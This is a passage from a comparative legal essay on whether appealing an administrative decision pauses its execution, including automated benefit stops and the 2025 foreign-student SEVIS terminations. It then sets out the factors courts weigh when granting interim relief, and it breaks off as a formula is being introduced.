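Most European countries that replied to ACA-Europe's survey of supreme administrative courts, *Techniques for the protection of private subjects in contrast with public authorities* (2022), said that going to court does not automatically suspend a decision. Nine said that it does: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Malta, Portugal and Sweden. According to the survey, the automatic pause is not absolute in these countries. Finland's answer concerned court judgments rather than administrative decisions.

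### Germany and Austria

Under section 80(1) of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, filing an objection (a request for review by the authorities) or a court action to annul a decision pauses that decision. If a city orders a restaurant to close its terrace and the owner objects, the terrace can stay open. The pause ends when the owner can no longer appeal or, if the owner loses in the first court, three months after the deadline for giving reasons for a further appeal.

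Section 80(2) contains four main exceptions:

- Public charges and costs. A resident has to pay a computer-generated waste collection bill despite objecting to it. The authority should still suspend collection if there are serious doubts about the bill's lawfulness, or if paying would cause unreasonable hardship that no overriding public interest requires.
- Urgent orders by police officers. German courts treat traffic signs and signals in the same way, so a driver cannot park in a no-parking zone by objecting to the sign.
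- Cases listed in other statutes. Section 75 of the Asylum Act, reproduced in LawEuro's *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, allows a court action to pause an asylum decision only in specified cases. The law firm Visaguard notes that the Residence Act often removes the pause when an authority refuses a residence permit.
- Orders for immediate execution. The authority can order this in the public interest or in the overriding interest of someone involved, but normally has to justify the urgency in writing.

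When an objection can have suspensive effect, the decision usually includes a note on this, according to *The Appeal Procedure Under the Administrative Court Rules*, a German government guide. A recipient should check that note first.

The third exception would probably apply to the woman in the 900-euro case. Germany's social courts have their own procedural code, which also makes an automatic pause the default. But if her benefit were the basic income for jobseekers, section 39 of Book II of the Social Code would remove the pause for a decision withdrawing that benefit. She would have to ask the social court to restore her payments. If the office also demanded repayment of earlier benefits, her objection would pause that demand.

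In Austria, a complaint to an administrative court generally pauses execution of the whole decision. Rajal, Klein and Üblagger (2025) explain in *Public and Administrative Law 2025* that without this pause, authorities could create situations that are hard to reverse before the law is clear. The authority can exclude the pause if imminent danger makes early execution urgent, but it must first weigh the interests on both sides, and the person can challenge the exclusion in court. Appeals to Austria's two highest public law courts do not automatically pause execution.

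An automatic pause preserves only what a person already has. If the woman were applying for the benefit for the first time and the office refused, pausing the refusal would still leave her without money. She would need an interim order requiring the office to pay her. Some courts can make orders of this kind. ACA-Europe cites a candidate in Luxembourg who was admitted to a competition after being excluded, and a provisional licence in the Netherlands.

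### France and the Netherlands

Under article L. 4 of France's Code of Administrative Justice, applying to a court does not suspend a decision unless a statute provides otherwise or the court orders a suspension. In *Huglo* (1982), the Council of State called the immediate force of administrative decisions the fundamental rule of public law.

French law makes an exception for people who receive the minimum income benefit, the RSA. Challenging a demand to repay an alleged overpayment pauses recovery, but challenging the withdrawal of the benefit itself does not restart the payments. The woman's position depends on the rule for her particular benefit, so it would be much the same in France as in Germany, although the two countries have opposite default rules.

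As in France, filing an appeal in the Netherlands does not automatically pause a decision, under article 6:16 of the General Administrative Law Act. *Schorsende werking van rechtsmiddelen bij bestuurlijke boetes* (Bröring, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Dutch justice ministry, traces the reasons that governments gave for applying this rule to fines. Ministers wanted quick punishment and feared that an automatic pause would encourage people to appeal. They also argued that the state can refund a fine with interest, and that anyone who needs a pause can ask a judge for one.

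The ministers relied on *Janosevic v. Sweden*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held in 2002 that the presumption of innocence does not prevent authorities from collecting a penalty before a court has ruled. Collection must stay within reasonable limits, which depend partly on whether the authority can restore the person's original position. According to Bröring and colleagues, the state's financial interest in receiving the money does not by itself justify immediate collection.

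Asking a judge for a pause helped few people. The researchers found only 28 Dutch rulings on requests to suspend a fine, and only two granted a pause because the fine exceeded a certain amount. Judges rarely considered the consequences of paying irreversible, since the state could return the money. There may have been few requests partly because most of the authorities in the study were willing to wait for payment during the objection stage, although some did so under informal policies that people might not know about.

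An automatic pause can also work against a claimant. ACA-Europe reports that in Dutch social security cases, an appeal to the higher court automatically suspends the first court's judgment. A claimant who wins in the first court can therefore still have to wait if the benefits office appeals.

### Welfare, disability benefits and Medicaid in the United States

American courts approach the problem through the constitutional right to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city stopped welfare payments. A caseworker gave them seven days' notice, and they could send a written statement to a more senior official, but they could appear in person only after the payments had ended. The US Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before stopping payments, because an eligible recipient might otherwise lose "the very means by which to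 live while he waits".

The hearing could be less formal than a full trial, but recipients had to be able to speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to decide on the evidence presented. *Goldberg* requires payments to continue until this first hearing is decided, but allows the government to stop them if the recipient loses, even if the recipient appeals further. Justice Black warned in dissent that the government might respond by investigating new applicants for longer before granting them anything.

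Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. George Eldridge had answered a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency, after obtaining medical reports, concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before the payments stopped, but a hearing came only afterwards. The Court weighed three things:

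1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce an error, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The majority considered Eldridge's need less severe than a welfare recipient's, because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty and he might qualify for welfare. It also thought that written medical reports were a more reliable basis for a decision than the disputed facts and questions of credibility in many welfare cases. Eldridge would receive the arrears if he won, but they would not undo the losses Justice Brennan described in his dissent, which were the foreclosure of the Eldridges' home and the repossession of their furniture.

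The woman's case is closer to *Goldberg* if her benefit depends on need. The second part of the *Mathews* test also helps her, because a match in a wage register is a weaker basis for a decision than a specialist's examination, and a short conversation might reveal that the office has the wrong person. An office with an error rate like Michigan's would find it hard to argue that a hearing adds little.

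Congress later gave disability claimants more than the Constitution required. They can now choose to keep receiving benefits while they appeal a finding that their disability has ended, until an administrative law judge decides the case. The deadline for requesting this is short, and the government may treat the payments as a debt if they lose.

Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, works similarly. Suppose a state writes to a man on 1 March that it will cut his home care on 11 March. Federal rules generally require ten days' notice, and if he requests a hearing before 11 March, his care normally continues until the appeal is decided. If he asks on 20 March, the state may restore the care but usually does not have to. If he loses, the state may make him repay the cost of care it provided only because he appealed. The risk of repayment discourages hopeless appeals,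 but it may also deter poor patients with good cases.

The state can shorten the notice to five days if it has facts that indicate probable fraud and has verified those facts through other sources where possible. An unexplained automated flag would be a weak basis for using that exception.

### Removal from a country

The European Court of Human Rights requires an automatic pause when a person has an arguable claim that removal would expose them to a real risk of death, torture or inhuman treatment. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), an Eritrean asylum seeker was held at a Paris airport after French officials refused him entry. He could ask an urgent applications judge to intervene, but the request did not by itself prevent his removal. The Court found that this violated his right to an effective remedy. France changed its law later that year.

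The automatic pause matters here because no later judgment can repair the harm, and a judge may not have time to read a request for a pause before the flight leaves. In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), a case about the collective expulsion of Roma asylum seekers, the Court had already rejected the argument that officials could be trusted to wait voluntarily.

Claims about family life receive less protection. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), French authorities removed a Brazilian man from French Guiana less than an hour after he applied to a court. The European Court of Human Rights held that an appeal on family grounds need not automatically suspend removal. It still ruled against France, because the speed of the removal gave a judge no real opportunity to examine his case. Software that schedules removals would therefore have to leave time for a court to act, even where filing an appeal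 does not automatically pause the removal.

### Copyright counter-notices

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects online platforms from liability if they promptly remove material after a valid complaint of infringement. Copyright owners often use software to find suspected infringements and send complaints in bulk. A user who thinks a complaint is mistaken can file a counter-notice, which the platform forwards to the complainant.

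The platform then restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant tells the platform it has sued to stop the alleged infringement. Restoring the material is a condition of the platform's protection against claims by the user, not a general duty to host it.

The counter-notice gives the user something close to an automatic pause, but only after about two weeks. It also means the complainant has to go to court, whereas most of the rules above leave that to the person affected. But two weeks can be too long for a video about an election. The user also has to disclose a name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court and declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. People with good defences may decide not to take that risk.

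### Uber's fine and its drivers' accounts

Under article 38 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR, a data protection fine does not take effect until the deadline for an objection or appeal has passed or, if the company files one, until it is decided. Bröring and colleagues explain that the legislature kept this rule from an earlier act at the suggestion of the data protection authority. The authority expected fined companies to file routinely, but did not see that as a serious problem because most would probably challenge a fine anyway.

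Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), an amending act from June, leaves article 38 unchanged. If a company asks a court for interim relief, the act also bars the authority from publishing the sanction until the court rules or the company withdraws its request.

Uber therefore does not have to pay the fine for its automated deactivations while its challenge is pending. That could take a long time, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that the company is still contesting the fines it received in 2023 and 2024. The pause may not last through a second appeal, because a court held that it did not under a similar rule in Dutch competition law.

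The drivers had no such protection. Their income from the platform stopped at once, and any review came afterwards. Yet Uber can recover a fine with interest if it wins, while a driver who misses a rent payment may not be able to undo the consequences.

There is a reasonable argument for treating fines and account suspensions differently. A fine punishes past conduct, so the public usually loses little by waiting for the money, but a driver who is cheating passengers can continue if the account stays open. That risk justifies immediate suspension when the evidence is strong and the danger is serious. It does not explain why low ratings should lead to suspension before anyone has looked at them.

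Dutch benefit claimants are also worse off than Uber. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit, combines digital records to find parents who may have failed to report a child's earnings. Bröring and colleagues put the maximum fine for this at about 2,800 euros. Before imposing a fine, the bank tells the parent and invites a response, but a later objection to the fine does not pause it. The bank may wait if the objection suggests that the fine will not stand, but the researchers found that this policy had little practical importance.

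The Dutch legislature has justified automatic pauses on the grounds that certain fines are large and severe. Yet given their means, having to pay 2,800 euros may hurt a parent more than a far larger sum hurts a multinational. The researchers criticise the reasons for the current exceptions as inconsistent and suggest considering a rule based on how severely a decision affects the person.

### Protection against harm and protection against delay

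An automatic pause protects people from harm that winning the appeal later cannot repair. It also helps those who would not know how to ask a judge for a pause, or could not ask in time. And it gives the authority a reason to handle the appeal promptly, because without a pause only the appellant suffers from a slow review.

The main argument against an automatic pause is that people will file weak appeals to gain time. The benefit of delay depends on the size of the fine. At 4% interest, delaying an 825 million euro fine by two years is worth about 66 million euros, far more than the lawyers are likely to cost, while delaying a 2,800 euro fine by six months is worth 56 euros. Charging interest on fines that a court upholds would remove most of this benefit.

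Welfare claims are different. If the woman in the 900-euro case knew she was not entitled to anything, the office might never recover the 3,600 euros it paid her during a four-month appeal.

Dutch competition law provides some evidence of strategic filing. Companies take about 90% of cartel fines to court. Bröring and colleagues discuss research, based on an analysis of the cases and interviews with 14 lawyers, which found that companies weigh the cost of litigation against the chance of success and the size of the fine. They also considered the benefit of delay, which could make an appeal worthwhile even when they expected to lose. In 2014 the legislature limited the automatic pause to at most 24 weeks during the objection stage. The government argued that companies litigated too often, and that some no longer existed by the time the authority tried to collect the fine.

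The same research shows why a high rate of appeals does not prove abuse. Companies had won a reduction or annulment in 16 of 18 cartel cases since 2010, so many of those that gained time also had good arguments. Not everyone who can get a pause uses it, either. The Dutch data protection authority imposed only one fine in 2018, of 600,000 euros on Uber, and the company paid without objecting.

Bröring and colleagues recommend a compromise for fines in which filing an objection pauses collection, but going to court afterwards does not. A government advisory committee proposed much the same in 1994, so that people would be heard at least once, and authorities could correct their mistakes, before anyone had to pay. This compromise suits automated decisions well because the objection may be the first time a person looks at the file. It also limits strategic delay, because the authority controls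 how quickly it answers the objection.

### Thousands of decisions at once

Suppose a program stops 10,000 payments of 900 euros in one night, 3,000 of them wrongly. Half of the people whose payments were wrongly stopped object immediately, as do 1,000 of the other 7,000. Internal review takes four months, and no court intervenes.

| Default | People wrongly without payments for four months | Money wrongly withheld in that time | Money paid to people not entitled to it |
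|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic pause | 3,000 | 10.8 million euros | 0 |
| Filing pauses the decision | 1,500 | 5.4 million euros | 3.6 million euros |

The automatic pause halves the harm to people who are entitled to the benefit, but does not help the 1,500 who do not object. It also costs the office money that it may have to recover from people who have already spent it. If AI made objecting so easy that all 10,000 people objected, nobody entitled to the benefit would go without it, but the office would pay 25.2 million euros to people who were not entitled to it. That expense would give the office good reason to check the flags before stopping any payments.

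Without an automatic pause, many of the 10,000 might ask a court for one, and a judge would have to consider each request. ACA-Europe's figures offer limited evidence that automatic pauses reduce this workload. In each of the five countries with automatic pauses that reported the figure, less than 4% of the supreme court's rulings concerned interim relief. The share was about 20% in the Netherlands, 39% in Italy and 50% in Hungary, none of which has a general automatic pause. But France and Poland also lack one and reported low shares, so other features of each system must matter too. The figures do not cover lower courts.

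Exceptions that require individual judgement are harder to apply when a program issues thousands of decisions. A German authority that orders immediate execution has to explain the special urgency in writing, but a program could insert the same explanation into 10,000 letters. German courts accept standard reasons for typical situations, such as withdrawing a dangerous driver's licence, but a general wish to save money would not usually show why one claimant's payment had to stop before her appeal was decided. In Austria, the authority has to weigh the interests in the case, which it cannot do if the program's only information about the claimant is her wages.

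Bröring and colleagues see the spread of digital fining as another reason to pause decisions during the objection stage. Automated decisions are more standardised, so authorities need more opportunity to consider individual circumstances afterwards, unless they invest more in the original decision.

A pause that begins when someone files an appeal also cannot prevent payments from being stopped the same night the decision is made. German courts can order an authority to reverse a decision it has already carried out, but the claimant has to apply and may miss a payment first. Article 38 of the Dutch act avoids this by delaying the fine from the start, and Medicaid's ten days' notice gives patients time to request a hearing while their care continues. If the office in the 900-euro case had to give similar notice, the woman could object before the next payment was due and would not have to get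 her payments restarted.

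## The four factors that decide whether execution pauses

If an appeal does not automatically pause a decision, the person affected has to ask for a pause. A judge usually has to rule on the request before either side has presented its full case, and may be wrong. Refusing the pause can ruin someone who later wins, while granting it can let someone keep money they had no right to. Courts have developed several tests, which mostly rely on four factors: how much harm execution or delay would cause (consequence), whether a later ruling could undo the harm (reversibility), whether the harm would come before that ruling (urgency), and how likely the appeal is to succeed (credibility).

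### Five tests

The leading American case is *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, asked a federal appeals court to stay his removal from the United States while it reviewed his case. The government argued that he first had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the removal was unlawful. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the appeals court would then have had to decide the case in order to gain the time to decide it. A court should instead consider:

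1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to succeed;
2. whether he will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
4. where the public interest lies.

The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government opposes the stay. Federal courts use this test well beyond immigration cases. A 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes Justice Gorsuch applying it in 2024, but adds that the Supreme Court rarely explains its emergency rulings, so outsiders can seldom see how the justices weigh the factors.

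Canada's Supreme Court demands less on the merits. In 1993 tobacco companies asked it to postpone new rules on health warnings while they challenged the law behind them. Redesigning the packaging would have cost the industry about C$30 million. Sopinka and Cory (1994), in *RJR -- MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)*, held that an applicant needs only a "serious question to be tried", meaning a claim that is neither frivolous nor vexatious. The applicant must also show irreparable harm, and the court then asks which side would suffer more. The companies passed the first two stages but lost on the third because public health outweighed their costs.

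Under article L. 521-1 of the French Code of Administrative Justice, a judge may suspend a decision if the matter is urgent and the applicant raises an argument that creates serious doubt about the decision's legality. In 2001 the Council of State defined urgency as sufficiently serious and immediate harm to a public interest or to the applicant's situation. It added that purely financial harm can qualify, even if it could be compensated later.

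In Germany, section 80(5) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure lets a court order or restore the suspensive effect that a statute or an authority has removed. The section lists no conditions. Courts weigh the interest in a pause against the interest in execution, starting with a quick look at the merits. If the decision is plainly unlawful, the public has no legitimate interest in executing it. If it is plainly lawful, the request usually fails. When the outcome is open, the court compares the mistake of refusing a pause to someone who later wins with that of granting one to someone who later loses.

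In 1989 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes almost all European states, adopted Recommendation R (89) 8. It sets out what member governments agreed national courts should be able to do, but does not bind those courts. Under the recommendation, a court should consider all relevant factors and interests. It may grant protection in particular if execution is liable to cause severe damage that would be difficult to repair, and if the case against the decision looks sound at first sight (a prima facie case).

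| Test | Consequence | Reversibility | Urgency | Credibility | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nken* | Injury to the applicant and to others | Irreparable injury | Not separate; part of irreparable injury | Strong showing of likely success | Public interest as a factor of its own |
| *RJR-MacDonald* | Which side would suffer more | Irreparable harm | Not separate; part of irreparable harm | Serious question to be tried | Presumption that restraining an authority harms the public |
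| France, L. 521-1 | Serious harm, as part of urgency | Not required | Immediate harm | Serious doubt about legality | Public interest, which judges weigh within urgency |
| Germany, section 80(5) | Interests on both sides | Adds weight to the side that faces lasting harm | Reasons for immediate execution | Prospects of success | A plain answer on the merits can settle the request |
| Recommendation R (89) 8 | Severe damage | Damage difficult to make good | Request possible before a court challenge | Prima facie case | Open list of other factors |

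The table has no column for two other considerations, which are how many people the pause would cover and what kind of order the applicant needs. Canadian courts hesitate more to suspend a rule for everyone than to exempt a few applicants from it. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies RJR-MacDonald Test for Mandatory Injunctions* discusses a 2018 case about making a broadcaster remove a name from its website. Because such an order requires someone to act, the applicant needs a strong prima facie case, not just a serious question.

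That distinction could hurt the woman in the 900-euro case. If the office had warned her, she could have asked a Canadian court to keep it from ending her payments, and would have needed to show only a serious question. Because the software stopped her payments the same day, the office could argue that she wants an order to pay and must meet the higher standard. She should answer that she is asking the court to suspend the decision, and that payment resumes only because the old award is still valid. The Council of Europe's text supports her argument because it expressly allows courts to restore an earlier situation.

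### Consequence

Consequence is what each side would lose if the interim ruling is wrong. A claimant can show her potential losses with a tenancy agreement, bank statements and a list of the people who depend on her income. The office can show how much it would pay during the appeal and whether anyone else would be in danger.

The size of the sum alone is a poor guide to how serious a loss is. In the Canadian case, the judges noted that each tobacco company earned well over C$50 million a year and might pass some of its costs on to smokers. A loss of 900 euros a month would be negligible to companies of that size, but it is the woman's entire benefit. Judges can also underestimate a consequence by looking only at a decision's formal effect. A platform may describe a suspension as a change to one field in a database, but the courier cannot work until someone changes it back.

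Public authorities have an advantage on this factor. Sopinka and Cory held that an authority need show little more than that it has a duty to protect the public and acted under that duty. Courts should then usually assume that stopping it would cause irreparable harm, because the two judges did not want courts to decide at this stage whether the government was governing well. That reasoning suits a challenge to a health law better than a dispute about one person's wages. The Canadian judges also said that the government has no monopoly on the public interest. The public has an interest in stopping payments to people who are not entitled to them, but it also has an interest in entitled people receiving them, and nobody yet knows whether the woman is entitled.

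### Reversibility

A harm is reversible if winning the appeal would put the person back where they were. Sopinka and Cory explained that "irreparable" describes the nature of a harm, not its size. A very large loss may be reparable if the other side can repay it, but a small firm that goes out of business has suffered irreparable harm. They also counted losses as irreparable if a court could measure them in money but the applicant could not recover them from the other side.

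The best evidence of whether harm can be undone is what happened to people who won earlier appeals. If an office says it can restore a payment or an account within a day, a judge should ask how long restoration took in previous cases, and whether those who won also recovered the flat, job or customers they had lost in the meantime.

*Nken* shows the danger of relying on a remedy that may not work in practice. The Supreme Court held that removal from the country is not automatically irreparable, because people can continue their cases from abroad and the government can help those who win to return. It cited the government's brief for this. According to *Nken v. Holder*, an encyclopedia article on the case, the government admitted to the Court in 2012 that its brief had given too favourable an impression of how reliably it returned wrongly removed people. The four factors stayed in use, and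 when a justice cited them again in 2013, the law professor Blackman (2013) recalled the faulty information.

### Why repayable money can be irreversible

Suppose two people each lose 900 euros a month for four months, then win their appeals and each receive 3,600 euros in arrears. The first had savings and has lost only the interest, about 30 euros at 4% a year. The second had no savings, fell behind with her rent and lost her flat in the third month. The arrears replace the missing payments but do not restore her home, her child's place at the local school or her record as a reliable tenant.

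If she could borrow 3,600 euros at an ordinary rate, she would be in nearly the same position as the first person. But a bank is unlikely to lend to someone whose only income has just stopped, especially if the office has accused her of fraud. The harm to her is therefore whatever she has to go without while she waits.

Courts disagree about how far to accept this. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a dismissed federal employee's lost pay was not irreparable harm, and that a lack of savings would not normally change that, because it was concerned that most dismissed employees could say the same. Four years earlier, in *Goldberg*, it had treated the loss of welfare as different because recipients need it to live on. French law applies more directly to the woman's situation, since financial harm can be urgent even if the state could repay it. In 2005, Germany's Federal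 Constitutional Court told courts dealing with basic subsistence benefits to examine the merits thoroughly before refusing interim payments or, if they have no time for that, to decide by comparing the consequences.

A claimant should therefore support a claim of poverty with evidence of her account balance, the date her rent is due, the landlord's warning letter and any refusal of credit, so that the judge can see how a missed payment would lead to a lasting loss.

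Her poverty also supports the office's argument, because the office may never recover what it pays her during the appeal. But it can spread that loss over its whole budget, while she would bear the full harm of an eviction herself. The two harms are closer in size when thousands of people ask for a pause at once, because the office's losses add up while the harm to each claimant stays the same.

### Urgency

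Urgency depends on whether the harm will become hard to reverse before the reviewer decides the appeal. If a landlord can evict the woman in ten weeks, she cannot wait thirty-seven weeks for the tribunal, but she can probably wait if the office promises a full review within five days. Useful evidence includes the date of an eviction hearing, a disconnection notice and the reviewer's published waiting times.

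Applicants often damage their case by waiting, because a judge may doubt that a matter is urgent if the person waited two months to ask for a pause. A claimant who spent that time trying to find out why her payments stopped should say so and enclose her letters, particularly if the office took a month to reply.

The speed of an office's software is not a reason to act fast, though an office can mistake it for one. A payment does not have to stop today just because a program can stop it in a second. The office's earlier conduct is often better evidence of urgency. An authority that left a discrepancy alone for three years will struggle to explain why it could not wait three more weeks for an answer. But some decisions cannot wait. If a bank sees a stranger emptying a customer's account, holding a hearing first would defeat the purpose of blocking the account.

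### Three factors cut both ways

Consequence, reversibility and urgency each have to be assessed twice, once for execution and once for delay.

| Factor | If the decision takes effect now | If the decision waits |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A claimant loses her only income | An office pays someone who is not entitled |
| Reversibility | She loses her home before the arrears arrive | He spends the money and cannot repay it |
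| Urgency | Her rent is due on Friday | A driver accused of assault has passengers booked tonight |

The same factor can weigh heavily on both sides, as irreversible harm does when a platform suspends a driver for assault. If another driver committed the assault, the suspended driver may lose his car within weeks, but if he did commit it, pausing the suspension may lead to a passenger being hurt that night. A judge therefore has to consider the harm to both the driver and passengers.

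Credibility works differently because both sides share a single scale. If an appeal has a 70% chance of success, the decision has a 30% chance of surviving, so evidence that raises one chance lowers the other by the same amount.

### Credibility

A challenge's credibility is its chance of success, judged on what is known when the person requests the pause. Any of the four grounds can make a challenge credible. The woman could show that the wage record has another person's social security number, that no law allows software to stop a payment, or that nobody heard her side. An argument that depends on one document or one provision is especially useful at this stage because a judge can check it in an hour.

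A judge can easily misjudge the credibility of a challenge when the decision-maker holds the evidence. In the humanities grants case, the argument about DOGE's powers was just as sound the first time, but it persuaded McMahon only after the government had disclosed its files. A judge who finds a challenge weak should therefore ask whether the applicant has had access to the material that would make it strong. The opposite mistake is to treat a challenge as stronger because the applicant is sympathetic. Someone who will lose her home deserves a quick hearing, but the prospect of eviction doesn't show whether the wages in the register are hers.

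An office may also point to its model's confidence score. Suppose the program that matched the woman to the wage record reported 98% confidence. If the program is well calibrated, 98 of every 100 matches with that score are correct. This helps establish whether the wages are hers, but not whether the office had the power to stop the payment automatically, owed her a hearing or should have deducted part of the money instead.

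Even on the evidence alone, her appeal may have much more than a 2% chance of success, despite the program's 98% confidence in the match. If the program made 50,000 matches at that level, about 1,000 would be wrong. If all 1,000 wrongly matched people appealed, but only 1,000 of the 49,000 correctly matched people did, half of the appeals would be justified. The score also predates her evidence, and a different social security number on the wage record could disprove the match at once.

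When a judge has nothing else to go on, a tested confidence score is a better guide than an uncalibrated first impression. The score would be more useful if the office recorded how often appeals succeeded at each level of confidence. A low score is easier to interpret, because an office that stopped a payment at 55% confidence acted on a match that was, by its own program's estimate, only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

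### Whether strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another

Suppose one claimant has a 40% chance of winning and faces eviction next week, while another has a 95% chance and enough savings to wait. If the law requires both probable success and irreparable harm, neither gets a pause, because the first isn't likely enough to win and the second wouldn't be irreparably harmed by waiting. If a strong factor can make up for a weak one, a judge could grant a pause to the first claimant, and perhaps to the second.

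In *Nken*, Justice Kennedy, joined by Justice Scalia, wrote separately that each factor is a requirement, so a court cannot excuse a weak showing of likely success because the harm is severe, or a weak showing of harm because the case is strong. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Virginia and other states, adopted a similar approach to preliminary injunctions in 2009. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, lets a strong showing on one factor partly make up for a weaker showing on another. Under its 2011 ruling in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, "serious questions" about the merits are enough if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the applicant, who must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

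The French test has two separate requirements, so a claimant with a perfect legal argument gets no suspension if she can comfortably wait. German courts are more willing to let strength on one factor make up for weakness on another, because plain illegality can be enough for a suspension and severe consequences can decide a case whose legal merits are uncertain. Canada also has separate requirements, but the one on the merits is easy to meet, so the decision depends mostly on the comparison of harm.

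Those who favour separate hurdles can argue that almost everyone facing removal, and many people losing a subsistence benefit, can show severe harm. If severity could replace merit, nearly all of them would get a pause, even where the legislature has abolished the automatic one, as Congress did for removals in 1996. Kennedy thought a stay should be harder to get as a result of that change. Fixed requirements also make different judges more likely to treat similar people alike.

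The argument for compensation is that a pause is meant to avoid the worse mistake, and how bad a mistake is depends on both its likelihood and its severity. A 40% chance of wrongly making someone homeless may be worse than a 60% chance of paying 900 euros too much. Under a strict threshold, severity no longer counts once the applicant falls even slightly below it.

For automated decisions, the stronger case is for letting a strong showing on one factor make up for a weak showing on another, with a minimum on each. The applicant should have to show a real case and a real prospect of harm, but a judge should then be able to weigh the two together. People who challenge software often cannot show that they will probably win until they have seen how it works, so a high threshold on the merits would reward a decision-maker for withholding that information. Without any minimum, however, if a program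 stopped 10,000 subsistence payments, a judge would face 10,000 equally severe cases with no way to tell them apart.

### The foreign students' records

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) checked almost every foreign student in the country against a police database in bulk. It compared SEVIS, the database that schools and officials use to record whether students are complying with the conditions of their stay, with the National Crime Information Center, which also includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never convicted.

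The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records the figures that Andre Watson, an ICE official, gave Judge Ana Reyes. Between 10 and 20 employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits, about 1.2% of the names. After checking whether the records belonged to the same people, they sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 valid visas.

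One list of 735 names included Akshar Patel, whom the police had once stopped for speeding and cited for reckless driving. A court had dismissed the case, and he had told the government about it at least twice. ICE emailed the list at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. The State Department replied the next afternoon and asked ICE to terminate the records of students without a valid visa. Fifteen minutes later, a division chief at ICE's parent department wrote, "Please terminate everyone in SEVIS". Watson said his staff had examined each criminal history closely. Reyes was not persuaded that anyone had considered whether Patel himself should lose his record. None of his lawyer's roughly 125 student clients had received notice.

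Students sued across the country, and Judge Jeffrey White heard a group of the cases in California. On 22 May he granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side until the court decides the case.

On consequence, the government argued that a termination was only a "red flag" prompting schools or agencies to look more closely. Its lawyer told Reyes that Patel had been lawfully present all along and did not have to leave. But Patel's record listed the reason as failure to maintain status, which the lawyer conceded was not the best choice. Reyes pointed out that ICE could have raised a red flag by writing to the universities. White found overwhelming evidence that schools treated a termination as the loss of lawful status and that students lost permission to work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. Terminations therefore harmed students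 in practice, even if the government described the legal effect correctly.

Reversibility was more contested. On 25 April, after a series of defeats, the government announced that it would reactivate the records, and it later argued that no irreparable harm remained. Courts split on that argument. White held that restoring a record could not undo the disruption to a student's education or job. According to the television station KVIA, he also found it was not "speculative" that, without an injunction, officials would "abruptly re-terminate" records without notice. The government had a reasonable point about students whose schools had taken no action before the records came back, because they had lost little. But an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and those students were as exposed to a second termination as everyone else.

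The students could also show urgency more easily. A terminated student could not lawfully continue a job while waiting for a ruling, and White issued his first temporary order the day after a student asked for it. The government never explained why a decision about old police records could not wait for a letter and a reply. When it asked White to suspend the injunction during its appeal, it had to meet the *Nken* test itself. White noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting, in Part, and Denying, in Part Motions to Stay Pending Appeal* (2025) that the government could not name any specific action the injunction had prevented.

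On credibility, the students had a strong legal argument. Federal regulations limit the reasons for which the government may end a student's status, and White found in April that none of the government's reasons qualified. The magazine Reason quotes his observation that "the overwhelming majority of courts" had found similar claims likely to succeed. The disagreement between American courts about separate hurdles therefore made little difference. A student at the University of Virginia, which is in the stricter Fourth Circuit, also obtained a temporary order (*Doe v. Noem*).

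Accurate matching did not help the government. The government's own quality check found 23 cases in which the police record belonged to someone else. If all 23 were among the 6,400 names sent to the State Department, the program and its operators had identified the right person 99.6% of the time. A confidence score based on that figure would have suggested that almost no student had a case. Yet most courts thought the students would probably win, because a speeding ticket, even when correctly matched, was not a legal ground for ending a student's record.

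White left most of the injunction in place in August 2025, but said officials could still arrest a student based on new and independent information. The injunction governed only the period before a final decision. By February 2026 the two sides had begun discussing whether they could resolve the remaining issues without the court, according to Brigstock and Yoder's *S.Y. v. Noem*, a summary of one of the related cases. In November 2026 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *W.B. v. Noem* still listed the litigation as ongoing, a year and a half after the students got their records back.

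## Weighing the factors: a formula and worked cases

A judge who lets a strong showing on one factor make up for a weak showing on another needs a way to compare the two. In 1978 the American law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that courts choose whichever interim ruling risks the smaller irreparable loss of rights. Posner (1986) turned that proposal into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*.

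Posner, a federal appeals judge, reviewed an order that made a small manufacturer of surgical staplers keep its distributor until trial. He wrote that a judge must "choose the course of action that will minimize the costs of being mistaken".

### Deriving the rule

A judge can wrongly refuse a pause or wrongly grant one. Let

- *q* be the chance that the appeal succeeds,
- *E* be the irreversible harm of executing a wrong decision,
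- *D* be the irreversible harm of delaying a right one.

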